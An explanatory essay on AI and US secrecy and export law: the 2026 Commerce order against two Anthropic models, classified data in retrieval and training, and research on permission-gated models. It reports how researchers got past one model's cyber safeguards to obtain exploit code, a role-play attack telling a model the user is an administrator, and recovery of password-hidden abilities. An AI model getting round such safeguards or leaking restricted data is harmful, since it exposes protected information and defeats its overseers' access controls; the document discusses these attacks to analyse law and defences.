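In its June 2026 order to Anthropic, the Commerce Department used export law to control who could use a model, regardless of what data had gone into it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

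On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

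Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. BIS can send one without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually to specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

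According to Mayer Brown, the letter had two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence organisations in certain countries. Freifeld of Reuters, who had seen the letter, reported that Lutnick warned of this risk and named China and Russia. According to News Times, Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

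Officials gave more reasons outside the letter. One told Axios that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed (*Scoop*, 2026). The official also wanted the model to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which could happen within weeks. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the Amazon technique made a "cyber weapon" operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

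Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor flaws. When the company repeated the test, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

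Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this technique gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The comparison does not rule out a more serious technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

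On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 remained under control, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This order is understandable because Anthropic knew which organisations were using Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was for the general public.

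Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

### Is using a model an export?

When someone uses Fable 5 over the internet, they send it a question and get an answer, while the weights stay on the servers. If such use counts as an export, export law covers access to a model as well as the transfer of information about how to build one. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* observes that providing access to an AI capability would then be much like providing controlled technical knowledge.

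Commerce had previously taken the opposite view of online software. Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on the bureau's website, under which remote use of such software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators did not think BIS already had that power.

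A related argument in the Harvard Law Review concerns deemed exports. Giving a foreign person in the United States a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write, can be a deemed export. Giving them object code, the version that a computer runs, is not, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A Fable user receives neither the weights nor the code, so it would be odd to treat the user as having received more than someone given object code.

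Distillation is probably the best reason to doubt the distinction between using a model and obtaining it. Someone who distills a model asks it a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which may transfer much of what the first model can do. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities in this way. But this argument relies on what users might do later, and BIS's position is that potential access is not a release. The argument is also much stronger for a company that sends millions of questions than for someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

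Rozenshtein suggests that the model's answers could be the export. An answer that helps somebody develop a controlled cyberattack tool might count as "technology", and the user plainly receives it. This avoids the remote-access difficulty, but it would justify controlling dangerous answers more easily than banning every foreign user. Rozenshtein argues that a complete ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers, and whether they could was in dispute. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help develop.

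The letter's scope is also difficult to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreign nationals from every country. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit ended without a ruling on whether access to a model is an export.

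Members of Congress also objected to the process. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked what evidence Lutnick had, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the 2018 act's consultation process for emerging technologies. At a hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that other agencies had not reviewed the department's letter and that the law did not require them to. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the decision came from a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", but did not say what the evaluation had found.

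Kessler also told the hearing that AI companies now know BIS can limit their models if they do not follow the government's voluntary review process. An executive order of 2 June set up this process, in which developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer doubts that the process is voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. The firm also notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, which would make it easier to block only foreign users next time.

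William Reinsch, who used to run export controls at the Commerce Department, thinks such a ban can backfire even if it is legal. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he argues that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other countries' products and deprive American companies of money for research, as happened with satellites and encryption. But he also considers uncontrolled access to AI dangerous, doubts that any technical fix will last, and sees no clearly better policy.

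The November 2026 rule that removed the entry for weights also limits remote access to advanced chips. A company needs a licence to export these chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Because the licence is for exporting the chips, BIS can restrict foreign companies' remote use of them without showing that logging in to a computer is an export.

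## How are classified records kept from AI systems that should not hold them?

Access to classified records is much narrower than access to export-controlled drawings, which an American engineer can usually show to any other US person in the country. To read a classified record, a person needs a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a "need to know", meaning their work requires that particular information. Executive Order 13526, the presidential order behind these rules, sets three levels of classification. Information is confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, secret if the damage could be serious, and top secret if it could be exceptionally grave.

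Clearance for a level does not give access to everything at that level. Agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each with its own list of people who may see it, so that one careless or disloyal employee can expose only part of it. Suppose a document has level *l* and belongs to a set of compartments *c*, while a reader has clearance *L* and access to a set of compartments *C*. The reader may open the document only if

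*l* ≤ *L* and *c* ⊆ *C*

An analyst with a top-secret clearance and access to {Iraq} cannot open a secret report in {China} without access to {China}. Even when an analyst has both the clearance and the access, somebody still has to judge whether the analyst needs the document.

A separate order, Executive Order 13556, covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. It includes tax records, many health records and some export-controlled technical data, so an unclassified missile drawing made for the Pentagon may well be CUI. People need a lawful government purpose to read CUI, but they don't need a clearance.

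### A rule about systems

ISOO's notice of 30 March 2026 applies these two orders to AI without creating any new kind of protected information. Whether paragraph 7 bans entering classified information or CUI into a system depends on what the system connects to and whether the agency has accredited those connections. Accreditation is an official's formal decision that a computer system is secure enough for information up to a certain level. The notice therefore does not bar any category from AI altogether. For example, a secret report may go into a chatbot on an accredited secret network but not into the same chatbot on the web.

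The wording of paragraph 7 leaves some doubt about rented servers. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude ran on the Pentagon's classified networks through platforms and cloud services operated by Palantir and Amazon Web Services. If a company's servers count as "external to the agency's control", the paragraph would prohibit this even on an accredited network. But the sentence continues with "otherwise connected to environments that are not accredited", which suggests that accreditation is the test throughout. The Pentagon's practice fits this reading. On 1 May it signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that these networks can hold information up to the secret level.

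ISOO distinguishes between open, closed and one-way systems to help agencies discuss what they are buying. Paragraph 7 does not use this distinction, so it prohibits an unaccredited system even if it is closed, and may allow an accredited one even if it is open. That could be a problem because a chatbot that learns from its users might carry a secret from one compartment to another without the secret ever leaving the network.

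ISOO's three kinds of system fit language models only loosely. ISOO describes closed systems as giving the same output for the same input, but most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary even when their weights are fixed. A model with fixed weights that looks up new documents every day is probably closest to the one-way system.

ISOO leaves most decisions to the agencies. It advises them to have their information, security and classification officials decide together what each AI system may receive, and to update their policies accordingly. The notice has no specific rule on training a model with classified records or on how an accredited system should keep one user's compartments from another user.

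AI may also help decide what is classified. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). A system must read a record to classify it, so an agency would need to accredit the system for the most sensitive record it might receive.

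### Looking records up

The usual way to use AI on secret material is to leave the secrets out of the model's weights and supply them through retrieval. German describes how this works for an intelligence analyst who covers Iraq. Before the analyst asks anything, staff convert the agency's reports into a searchable form and put them in secure libraries. Software indexes each passage by its meaning, so a search can find relevant passages even if they use different words from the question.

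The analyst then asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches only the library that the analyst has clearance to use, finds recent classified reports on naval deployments, and places the relevant passages in the context of a commercial model running on secure servers. The model uses them to write an answer. When the session ends, the system can delete the question and the answer.

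Suppose an Iraq analyst asks for the real names of US agents in China. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the data company Unstructured, gives a request of this kind as an example of one that must never succeed. A search of the analyst's library finds nothing, because the library contains no classified reports on China. The model cannot supply the names from memory either, because its training data did not include them. It may still discuss China using public information, and could infer something sensitive from that.

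This design depends on ordinary software checking permissions before the model reads anything. An agency could instead search every library and instruct the model not to reveal what a user may not see. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, tested how well such instructions work, using questions about hospital records with four permission levels for each of four kinds of staff. The model had the record in its context, and an answer counted as a leak if it included anything above the user's level. Their own method, PERMIT, adjusts the model's internal states as it writes, without changing its weights, and uses a different adjustment for each permission level.

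| Method | Answers that leaked, Llama 3.1 8B | Answers that leaked, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Rules in the model's instructions | 9.0% | 42.2% |
| PERMIT | 0.0% | 2.5% |

When the researchers added attacks, such as telling the model to pretend that the user was an administrator, Llama leaked in 14.0% of cases with written rules and 1.0% with PERMIT. The models tested were small, and larger ones probably follow instructions better. But a 1% leak rate would be unacceptable for the names of secret agents, and Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They recommend adding PERMIT to existing access controls, not replacing them with it. Those controls can keep the search from retrieving the China reports, so that the model has nothing from them to leak.

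### Training on secrets

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing a different approach, in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the companies would train copies of their models in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to test the idea first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

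The argument for training a model on classified records is that it could learn from far more material than fits in its context. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that such a model could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events the public does not know about. Feldman writes in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026) that a model trained on the open internet has little information about an agency's objectives. Retrieval, which supplies records to the model when it answers, adds a delay, requires well-maintained databases and may not match the fluency of a model fine-tuned on the agency's own material.

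Classified records are hard to keep separate once a model has been trained on them, because training doesn't preserve their labels. If a company fine-tunes a model on an Iraq report and then on a China report, both change the same weights, and nothing marks which change came from which report. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it nearly impossible to separate privileged knowledge cleanly from general ability without making the model worse.

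The safe label for such a model, under the rule for documents, is the highest classification level in its training data plus every compartment the data came from. Only people with access to both {Iraq} and {China} could use a model trained on the two reports, which would exclude both the Iraq analyst and a China analyst. If the agency let them use it anyway, "compartmentalization goes out the window," as Raymond puts it.

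Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised the same concern about the Pentagon's plan. According to Engadget, he worried more that a shared model would give secrets to staff without the right clearance than that the secrets would become public, since the military would keep the models to itself. Businesses have a similar problem. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company's access controls "can completely break down" if it fine-tunes one model on data from separate departments and lets everyone use it. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) considers the risk greater when such a model also uses retrieval.

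An agency can train a separate model for each level of access, which *DOMBA* (2024) describes as the basic approach. This is feasible for three levels but not for compartments. With *n* compartments, 2ⁿ sets of access are possible, so ten compartments give 1,024. An agency would not need a model for every set, but it would need many, and would have to retrain several whenever a compartment received important new reports.

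There has been little public sign of the plan since March. The agreements of 1 May concern deploying models on classified networks, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced that training on classified data has begun. Some models on these networks have been trained on military material. Scale AI, for example, fine-tuned Defense Llama on military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence guides, according to Feldman. This material is general professional knowledge rather than the contents of secret reports.

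The Pentagon has been replacing Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits on their use. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that by September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael now wants several models available at once, because the leading company changes so often. Retrieval suits this well because an agency can replace the model and keep the library, whereas secrets stored in the weights would have to be trained into each new model.

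### Rules written for files

Training on intelligence data also has to comply with Executive Order 12333, first issued in 1981, which governs how US intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information, particularly about US persons. The order is separate from the classification rules and can cover information that isn't classified, such as an American's phone number.

In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, issued interim guidance on applying the order to AI. Under the guidance, an agency that buys a finished model has not "collected" the model's training data as long as it cannot access the data in its original form. But if an agency trains a model on information covered by the order, it must follow its usual rules on keeping, searching and sharing that information. Feldman reads the guidance as applying those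 rules to the trained model as well as the data.

Feldman argues that applying these rules to AI models cannot work, because the rules assume separate records that staff can tag, query and delete. The Pentagon's version lets an agency keep unevaluated information about US persons for at most five years. If one document in a training set reaches that limit, the agency may have to discard the whole model, since it cannot reliably remove the document from the weights. Staff must also keep searches for such information narrow and justify them in writing. The guidance would apply these requirements to some prompts, although a prompt does not look up a record. Only people who need the information may receive it, so a user would need permission to see everything in the training set, perhaps millions of documents.

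Feldman expects cautious agencies to respond by buying commercial models that they can neither inspect nor adapt, instead of training their own. The guidance says that the rules apply "where applicable", which could allow an agency to skip the ones that make no sense for a model, but Feldman doubts that a risk-averse legal department would rely on that phrase.

Retrieval avoids most of these problems. Each report remains a separate record with its own label and date. When the five years are up, staff delete the report and its entry in the search index, and the model can no longer find it. The system can log each search, check it against the user's permissions and ask for a justification. Staff would also have to delete copies in logs and saved answers, but intelligence agencies had to track down copies long before they used AI. Feldman agrees that existing law fits retrieval more easily,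 and objects mainly that this pushes agencies towards a less capable design. The argument therefore counts against applying the old rules to trained weights, but not to AI in general.

The argument is also stronger for some rules than for others. Treating every prompt as a database query achieves little if the model cannot reproduce the records. But requiring users to have permission for the whole training set is not absurd, because it applies the document rule to a model that cannot keep its sources apart and would prevent the leak that Mehta and Raymond describe.

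Feldman would instead exempt models if their developers can show that the models do not memorise or reveal protected information, so that compliance depends on what the user sees. Developers could use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much a model learns from any one record. They could also filter the model's outputs and test it by trying to extract data. This approach suits secrets less well than personal details about Americans, which an agency usually does not want the model to learn anyway. An agency that trains a model on its China reports wants the model to learn their contents, and differential privacy for single records does little to hide a fact that appears in hundreds of reports.

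### Permissions inside the model

If a model could enforce permissions within its own weights, an agency could train it on secrets and still let people with different clearances use it. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, adds a subtle signal about the user to each question and trains the model to give sensitive information only when the signal shows that the user is authorised. But the knowledge stays in the weights for every user, so security depends on the model's behaviour. Earlier researchers had trained models to hide abilities from anyone without a password, and a few demonstrations were enough to recover those abilities.

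Training separately on each body of data gives stronger protection. *SecureLLM* (2024) did this and then combined only the parts that a particular user could access, so the other parts could not leak. The tests used Llama 2 7B, a weak model even then, and the paper acknowledges that practical use would need a much stronger one. DOMBA balances two models trained on different data and favours words to which both assign a high probability, so a fact that only one was trained on rarely appears. This protects secrets, but it would also tend to hide them from people with permission to see them.

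*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a public model whose weights can be rearranged with a secret key to form a second model. The key lists the parts of the model, about 5% of its weights, that must swap places. Without the key, the model runs as an ordinary public model. The researchers fine-tuned the second model on private data while penalising any change in the public one.

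El Feghali and colleagues taught the second model 400 invented biographies. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it. They then tried to extract the biographies without the key by fine-tuning the public model on half of them, but after 100 passes through the data it still produced nothing from the other half. An attacker with 90% of the key also recovered almost nothing. These results are good, but the models had only 180 million and 650 million parameters, far fewer than the ones the Pentagon uses. The researchers have no proof that the method is secure, and they found that private fine-tuning leaves traces showing roughly which weights the key moves.

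The researchers also built a version with three keys, each of which unlocked an additional language. A higher key also unlocked everything below it. This matches the three levels of classification, but compartments are not nested. An agency would need one key for Iraq and another for China, each of which worked alone, and a model that still worked when a user had both.

In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) studied combinations of this kind, but with restrictions instead of keys. To suppress a 1.7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, they reduced the capacity of selected parts of the model, with a different setting for each kind of user. A user under two restrictions gets both reductions at once. They chose the settings using half of the test questions. On the other half, the settings suppressed at most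 half as much knowledge as on the first, and the cybersecurity setting suppressed none.

Combining restrictions generally did not bring the suppressed knowledge back, but it could damage the rest of the model. Vanagas and colleagues proved that this damage has no general limit, because two settings that are harmless separately can together make a model fail every question it should answer. An agency would therefore have to test each combination of compartments that its staff hold.

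The biographies in El Feghali and colleagues' experiment were also easier to protect than most secrets. The researchers made up each person's age, profession, hobby and salary, so the public model could not have inferred them from anything else it had learned. But port schedules, satellite photographs and sailors' social media posts all give some indication of a warship's position, and a model can learn from these without any key.

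## Does the law cover secrets that a model works out from public information?

If a model works out a US warship's position from port schedules and sailors' posts, the position might be secret even though none of the sources is. The US rules on government secrets, nuclear weapons and exports each treat such a conclusion differently, as does EU data law.

The classification rules call this compilation, which means bringing together items that are harmless individually but sensitive together. Section 1.7(e), as reproduced in ISOO's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. The Navy could therefore classify a table of unclassified port visits if the whole table showed a pattern of patrols.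 The order is still in force. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) confirmed in August that it defines the rules for confidential, secret and top-secret information.

But the order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. If a Navy analyst asks a model on a secure network to find the warship, the Navy can classify the answer. Section 1.7(e) does not apply when a journalist gets the same answer from a commercial chatbot.

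An authorised official must also decide that the compilation needs protection. A contractor who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide. Officials made 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. At that rate, they could not review the answers of even one busy chatbot. An agency can use a classification guide to list sensitive combinations in advance, but only those its staff think of. ISOO's March 2026 notice on AI covers what staff put into AI systems but has no rule for compilations that a system produces.

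Officials may classify only government information, and this limit matters in a current dispute. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Cryptology is one of the subjects that officials may classify, but these findings came from private companies. The government asked the companies to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. If the findings had concerned the design of nuclear weapons, US law would have restricted them from the moment of discovery.

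### Secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data" about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to generate energy, except data the government has declassified. Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that such data are "born classified", meaning they are restricted as soon as they exist, without any official's decision and whether or not they belong to the government. A physicist who works out a weapon design at home has therefore created Restricted Data.

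Under the Act, the physicist may create the data but may not communicate it to anyone without authorisation. Quist points out the odd consequence that somebody could create such data and then not be allowed to possess it, for lack of a security clearance. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that communicating or receiving Restricted Data is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that somebody will use the data to injure it. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the law.

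In practice the restriction has been less automatic. Under regulations that the Energy Department published in 1998, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must decide personally and in writing before the department treats privately generated information as Restricted Data. Quist reports that a Secretary first did this on 26 June 2001, for information about a laser process for separating isotopes. Earlier, in the 1960s, four companies had stopped their uranium enrichment research at the government's request. A former head of the department's classification office told Secrecy News that some laser fusion technology from the company KMS Fusion was considered classified in the early 1970s. In all these cases officials were dealing with a few companies they could identify. Requiring a personal decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would be a very slow way to deal with a model that answers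 millions of people.

### People who worked it out

In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few physicists with recent doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. The laboratory judged their final design credible, although nobody built it. The experiment tested fairly directly whether secrecy about designs would keep a new country from getting the bomb, and it suggested that competent physicists could design one without the secrets.

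In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton who considered himself a below-average physics student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. His design is weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment, since it may not work. Phillips wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium, because "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could".

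The case that reached a court began in 1978, when *The Progressive*, a political monthly, asked the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about government secrecy. Morland, who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, spent six months reading, interviewing officials, and visiting weapons factories and museums, and wrote an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Four scientists with no classified knowledge of hydrogen bombs reviewed the draft. In *Born Secret*, they recall finding serious technical errors and no quantitative detail, but also some plausible ideas that were new to them (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). They thought that any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably reach the same ideas, and that a country starting from the article would still need a multibillion-dollar programme.

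On 8 March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop publication. It accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge issued a temporary order the next day and a preliminary injunction later. The government dropped the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, and *The Progressive* then published the article. DeVolpi and colleagues put the delay at half a year, the longest a US court had imposed on a publication. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful.

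The case shows that a determined amateur could come close enough to a secret to alarm the government. It is less clear how much Morland inferred, because he talked to many insiders, who may have told him more than they meant to. Secrecy News also notes that the dispute concerned secrets that already existed, not a new invention. The lawsuit itself gave information away, because once the government had called the article secret, any reader could conclude that some of it was right. DeVolpi and colleagues had been unable to tell from the draft how closely Morland's diagrams matched real warheads.

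Withholding information has sometimes worked, though. Quist writes that physicists in the United States kept several papers on nuclear fission out of the journals from 1940, before the government asked them to. One contained a measurement showing that a common material would work well in reactors. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and gave up on the material for the rest of the war. They could have worked out the withheld fact themselves, so the secrecy helped only because the published paper would have corrected their mistake.

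### When public information stops being public

Export law takes nearly the opposite approach from the Atomic Energy Act. ITAR excludes information in the "public domain", and the EAR exclude "published" information. Just Security gives three reasons why a model's answers may fall outside these exclusions, even though the model trains mostly on public text.

A model can combine scattered public facts into a working method that no source contains, or go beyond those facts. Nobody has published the result, so it may be controlled even though each fact is excluded as public information. The ITAR exclusion covers only information released through certain channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published, whereas the EAR exclusion also covers websites that are open to the public. A fact that a model learned from a web forum could therefore count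 as published under the EAR but not as public domain under ITAR. A chatbot does not publish an answer by giving it to one user, since both exclusions require the information to be available to the public at large.

The last reason matters only for new information. If a model repeats a paragraph from a library book, people can still find that paragraph in the library. The exclusions therefore cover most of what a chatbot writes. The difficult cases are answers that combine public facts in a new way.

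The Law Reform Institute's test is good evidence that models can produce controlled information, since models from all four developers probably did so when asked plain questions. The institute's ITAR expert used to work for the State Department, analysing whether particular items were controlled. The testers chose their categories from the US Munitions List, ITAR's list of military items.

The testers did not check the answers or measure how often models produce such information. They kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone get around the rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The published account also does not distinguish information that a model pieced together from information that it had read, for example in a controlled document posted online. On the other hand, someone willing to use tricks would probably have got more information. Just Security cites research in which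 professional testers bypassed models' defences more than 70% of the time.

If such an answer goes to a user in China, it has been exported, and Just Security argues that the exporter is the developer, at least when the same company builds and runs the model. The EAR define an exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control" the sending of an item abroad. The user cannot be the exporter, because the user is the recipient. The developer decides who gets access and which safeguards to install, so it has real, if imperfect, control. Civil penalties for export violations do not depend on fault, so a developer could be liable even if the user had tricked the model.

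The argument is plausible, but it stretches the definition, because a developer usually does not know what its model has just written or to whom, whereas a company that ships a radar knows what it is shipping. Neither the State Department nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs when Just Security published the argument.

Developers may have the same problem inside their own offices. If a foreign employee tests an unreleased model and it produces controlled data, the developer has probably made a deemed export. Lawfare warns that under ITAR this can affect safety testing especially, because even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about how a model could help weaponise a disease may raise the problem. Just Security recommends the plans that universities and defence contractors already use, which include logging, screening and staff training.

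### Sensitive by deduction

EU data law protects information about people rather than weapons, and it covers deductions more broadly than any of the US rules. In case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The ethics commission published parts of these declarations on its website, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can compare it with the person's own name and deduce the person's sexual orientation. In August 2022 the court held that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait through such a deduction fall under Article 9 of the GDPR, the ban on processing sensitive data.

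The deduction does not have to be certain. In 2024 the same court treated online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell as health data, even though the customer might be buying them for someone else.

Article 9 can also apply to the inference itself, because inferring is a form of processing. A shop that has a model guess which customers are pregnant needs an exception even if it never shares the guesses. It is hard to decide which inferences should count, since a surname can suggest a religion and a shopping list can suggest an illness. Solove argues that nearly all personal data become sensitive once such inferences are possible. If regulators applied the ruling to every possible inference, most text about people in a training set would fall under Article 9.

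### Having knowledge and passing it on

These laws restrict different acts, as the table shows.

| Law | When it covers a conclusion drawn from public facts | What it forbids without authorisation or an exception |
|---|---|---|
| US classification | An official has classified it, and the government owns or controls it | Disclosing it to someone without clearance and a need to know |
| Atomic Energy Act | From creation, if it concerns nuclear weapons or material | Communicating it |
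| Export control | It is controlled technical information that nobody has published | Sending it abroad or releasing it to a foreign person |
| EU data law | It reveals a sensitive trait of an identifiable person | Processing it, which includes inferring it |

All four can make it unlawful for a person or company to pass on what a model has worked out, but none stops the model from working it out. EU law comes closest because it can forbid a company to ask for the inference, though the company's model can still make it if someone else asks. A ban on communication may be enough for a government that wants to stop a secret from spreading, but it doesn't help a developer that wants to keep the secret from the model itself.

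Zhang and Henderson of Princeton consider whether a model could itself be secret from creation. They think a model that writes instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it drew only on public sources, because that was how the government treated Morland's article. In their view, a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be restricted. But once the weights are public, nobody can reliably filter what users get out of them. If users could retrieve a weapon design from such a model, its weights might have been Restricted Data from the moment training put the design in them.

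Zhang and Henderson suggest that the restriction might cover only the weights responsible for the nuclear information. This would be hard to apply, since nobody can reliably find and remove a particular fact from a model's weights. Their argument also works better for a design that a model has memorised than for one it could work out. A model that has learned only public physics does not contain a bomb design until it produces one, just as a physics student who could design a bomb is not a secret document. Zhang and Henderson do not settle at what point a synthesis becomes classified when an AI system reconstructs a secret through its own research.

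The laws also treat published weights differently. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rescinded export entry for model weights did not cover published ones. The Atomic Energy Act has no general exclusion for published material, so a developer who put a model containing a weapon design on the web might have complied with the export entry but broken the Act.

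A prosecutor would still have to show that the developer had reason to believe somebody would use the data to injure the country. Zhang and Henderson think this would not be difficult. In *The Progressive* case, the judge seems to have assumed this requirement was met once the government showed that the information could do harm. AI companies have also warned publicly that their models might soon help people build nuclear and other weapons, and a court could treat the warnings as evidence of what the companies knew. That would create a bad incentive, because a company that says nothing would be legally safer than one that warns the public.

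### Can a government ban a synthesis?

One practical objection to such bans, raised in Just Security, is that developers cannot reliably judge whether an answer is export-controlled as the model writes it, partly because that depends on the recipient. It may be legal to send an answer to a Canadian in Canada without a licence but illegal to send the same answer to a Russian in Russia. A chatbot cannot reliably identify its users, who can lie about who they are. If a developer instead blocked everything that might be controlled, the model would be of little use in aerospace, advanced manufacturing and many other fields, and users could switch to Chinese models.

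Nuclear secrets are a much narrower subject, but a developer without clearances cannot look up what is secret. It can block answers that look like weapon designs, but cannot check whether a design the model pieces together matches a real one. Zhang and Henderson therefore want the government to publish clear thresholds and tell developers how to test their models. They say that private conversations with officials might work for a few large companies but not for the many smaller ones that will follow. Mayer Brown similarly suggests that, for export control, BIS could publish the technical parameters that concern it in a temporary category on its control list.

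These objections are strong against a ban on everything covered by ITAR or the EAR, but weaker against a ban on a few kinds of answer. Just Security itself recommends strict expectations for the most dangerous technologies and more flexible ones for others. It also recommends that the government consider whether foreign models can already provide the same information.

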